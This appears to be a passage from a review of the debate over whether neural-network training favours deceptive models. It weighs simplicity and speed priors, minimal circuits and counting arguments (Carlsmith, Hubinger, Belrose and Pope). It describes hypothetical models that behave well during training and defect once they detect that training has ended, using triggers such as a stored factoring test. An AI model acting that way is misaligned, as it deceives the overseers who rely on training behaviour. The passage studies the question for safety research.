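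Fifty bits are a tiny share of a network's capacity, but under a prior that halves a program's weight with every bit, they give odds of about 10^15 to 1. Whether this difference matters depends on why training would favour short goals. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, in which case 50 parameters hardly matter. If training instead follows a function prior close to 2^-K(f), the 50 bits matter enormously. But 50 extra bits of code for deciding when to behave well would then cancel the advantage, and Carlsmith thinks deceptive models may need such code.

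Carlsmith also points out that if training selects strongly for the simplest long-term goal and its path is irrelevant, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, merely because that goal is shorter. He is sceptical of this odd prediction, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored. Hubinger separately considers the case where the path matters, and expects deception there too, because turning an existing goal into a long-term one is a small change that quickly improves performance.

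### The cost of working out how to behave

A deceptive model must do reasoning that an honest one can skip. It has to decide to cooperate with training and keep checking whether to stop. Carlsmith estimates how much computation the decision to cooperate takes in a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 operations in sequence. If the decision takes at least ten of those operations, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. He guesses that this extra computation matters more than saving a millionth of the parameters, but adds that both effects could be too small to matter. The estimate may not apply to a model with a memory, which need not repeat the decision for every input.

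The speed priors defined earlier lead to a different conclusion. In the 2016 variant, which divides a program's weight by its runtime, running 0.1% longer adds a penalty of only 0.0014 bits. A deceptive program that is 50 bits shorter than a non-deceptive one would lose its advantage only if it ran 2^50 times as long. Schmidhuber's version counts length twice, so the program would have to run 2^100 times as long. On these figures, excluding deceptive models would require a far harsher penalty on computation than either prior imposes, such as a strict limit on the number of steps.

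*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares an honest program with two deceptive ones. The faster deceptive program stores a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has factored a particular very large number.

| Program | What it stores | Length compared with honest | Runtime compared with honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a close stand-in for the intended goal | – | – |
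| Slow deceptive | the simplest goal | shorter | longer |
| Fast deceptive | both goals and the test | longer | slightly longer |

The fast deceptive program does worse than the honest one on both length and runtime, so neither kind of prior favours it. Whether the slow deceptive program does better than the honest one depends on how many bits of length count as much as a given amount of runtime. The post's author expects storing a fact to be penalised less than working it out repeatedly, because a search has to consider wrong candidates too. But this is doubtful if each doubling of runtime counts as one bit. A blind search through 2^50 possibilities would then add a penalty of roughly 50 bits, the same as it saves in length, but a model that already understands its developers could reach the answer in a few steps.

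The author suggests starting training with very little computation per input and adding more only until the model performs well. The slow deceptive program would not have time to finish its reasoning. This approach fails if the model can carry memories from one task to the next, because it could work out its strategy once and reuse it.

Hubinger thinks that a strong speed penalty would hurt performance too much for developers to use it. His evidence is an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest networks that fitted the training data did worst on new data. He infers that the fastest solutions generalise badly because real data follow a simplicity prior. But shrinking a network also removes spare weights, which leaves fewer ways to implement simple functions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of runtime.

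He also considers penalising average computation instead of the maximum. This would favour models that answer easy inputs directly, without deceptive reasoning, but on hard inputs the solution that uses the least computation might still include such reasoning.

### Small circuits that search

Even a very strong penalty on computation might not exclude deception. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had asked whether the fastest way to solve a problem could ever involve deception. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that it could, under two assumptions. First, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well takes in training examples, searches for a policy that fits them, and runs that policy. Second, on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

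Hubinger then merges all the tasks into one large task. A circuit does well enough on the large task exactly when it does well enough on average across the original tasks, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. That circuit still runs the deceptive policy when given the bad task. The size penalty applies to the circuit that searches for a policy, and the smallest such circuit does not necessarily find the smallest policy.

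A commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other behaviour, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Another asked why the smallest circuit would search when it could have the finished policies built in. Hubinger replied that a table of policies grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure does not, so with enough tasks the learning procedure is smaller.

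This reply works better for circuit size than for runtime. *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021) discusses whether a lookup table would always be faster, and Christiano commented that it would be if the program could read only the entry it needs. A full table for 30-bit inputs has about a billion entries. A program could find the right one after reading the 30 bits, but a circuit has to contain the whole table.

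Carauleanu adds that gradient descent might also apply the penalty to the inner search, which would restore some of the protection. Hubinger shows that a small circuit does not rule out deception, but does not estimate how often the smallest circuit for a realistic task would be deceptive.

### The same count applied to overfitting

Hubinger also makes the simplicity argument by counting, reasoning that there are far more deceptive models because only one set of values makes a model a Jesus, whereas almost any long-term goal makes it a Pascal. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit, fitting the training data but failing on new inputs.

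Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems, yet the network generalised. An inability to represent bad solutions cannot explain this. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks had weights close to those of networks that generalised.

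They think the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing seems to favour one over another. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if every orientation of a die were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

They raise a similar objection to the simplicity argument, which is that a comparison has to count the whole program. An overfitting network could seem simpler than one that adds correctly if it does something very simple outside the training set, such as always returning the same number. But its program also has to store 992 answers of about 14.3 bits each, or roughly 14,000 bits in all, and a program for addition is much shorter. Hubinger compares only the goals and assumes that the rest of the program has the same length, so his argument needs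 the same check.

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks count against deception. They argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a deceptive model must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that training is over. They also argue that deep networks act like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. This second argument is weaker for models that write out intermediate steps. Belrose and Pope put the probability that deception will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

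### Counting implementations instead of goals

Hubinger replied in the discussion of the essay that the overfitting argument counts functions when it should count the programs that implement them. A straight line through some data points is one function, but many programs draw it, including padded ones, and counting them all favours the line over a list of memorised points. He agreed that counting functions does not work and said that his own argument had always been about their implementations. A critic answered that the talk had counted only one "Jesus", meaning the honest model, although many weight settings would produce that model. Hubinger said that the talk had simplified the matter.

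Another commenter on the essay explained how the count and the simplicity argument can be equivalent. A program that contains "the goal is" and then reads whatever bits are in memory is shorter than one that also specifies the goal. Suppose the goal takes 100 bits. An honest model needs all of them to be right, while a deceptive model, on this argument, behaves well in training whatever they are. Together, the deceptive models then have 2^100 times the weight of the honest one, although each is equally long.

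These 100 bits are dead code on the training data but not elsewhere, like the weights that affected Bushnaq's animal classifier only on indoor photographs. Deception therefore differs from overfitting in how it responds to more data. More addition problems shift the odds from memorising towards the rule, but if a deceptive model answers every training example correctly, more examples of the same kind do not change its odds against the honest model. The success of ordinary generalisation therefore does not refute the argument for expecting deception, but it shows that a count of functions or goals proves nothing by itself.

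Whether random weights are more likely to produce deceptive or honest behaviour depends on how probable each behaviour is, as well as on how many there are of each kind. Suppose there are 2^20 deceptive behaviours, about a million, and one honest behaviour that random weights produce with probability 2^-30. If each deceptive behaviour has probability 2^-60, their total probability is 2^-40, and the honest behaviour is 1,024 times as likely as all of them combined. If each has probability 2^-45, their total probability is 2^-25, which is 32 times that of the honest behaviour.

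The calculation with 100 free bits also assumes that a model stores its goal in a separate place, where the goal can be changed without breaking the planning procedure. Belrose and Pope think that training is unlikely to produce such a model, because keeping a planner ready for every possible goal is inefficient. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. If a network's goal is spread across many habits and rules of thumb, changing it would mean changing many weights together, and most random changes would make the network worse at its task.

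A reviewer of the essay gave an example of training data ruling out an unwanted goal. An agent in a video game learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to make the agent seek the coin. Many stranger rules would also have fitted those games, but they were presumably more complicated. The commenter who defended the count replied that this agent was far too limited to behave well as part of a plan, so we can learn little from the case about models that could.

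*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returns to the choice of what to count, using Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint at random. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling minds. The author answered that this is another count with the same problem. Most DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might give it no legs, but evolution made legs common.

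Engineers choose the distribution of a neural network's initial weights, so guess-and-check from that distribution would give honest and deceptive behaviours definite probabilities among the networks that fit the training data. Gradient descent could still favour one behaviour more than its volume implies, as in the formula by Scherlis and Belrose. Hubinger, Carlsmith, and Belrose and Pope argued from assumed lengths, rough estimates of capacity or general biases, and did not measure the volume of either behaviour. One could train a model to behave well only when its input looks like training data, then compare its local volume with that of an ordinary model with the same training loss. But this would compare only two networks, and the counting argument concerns the total volume of all the deceptive ones.
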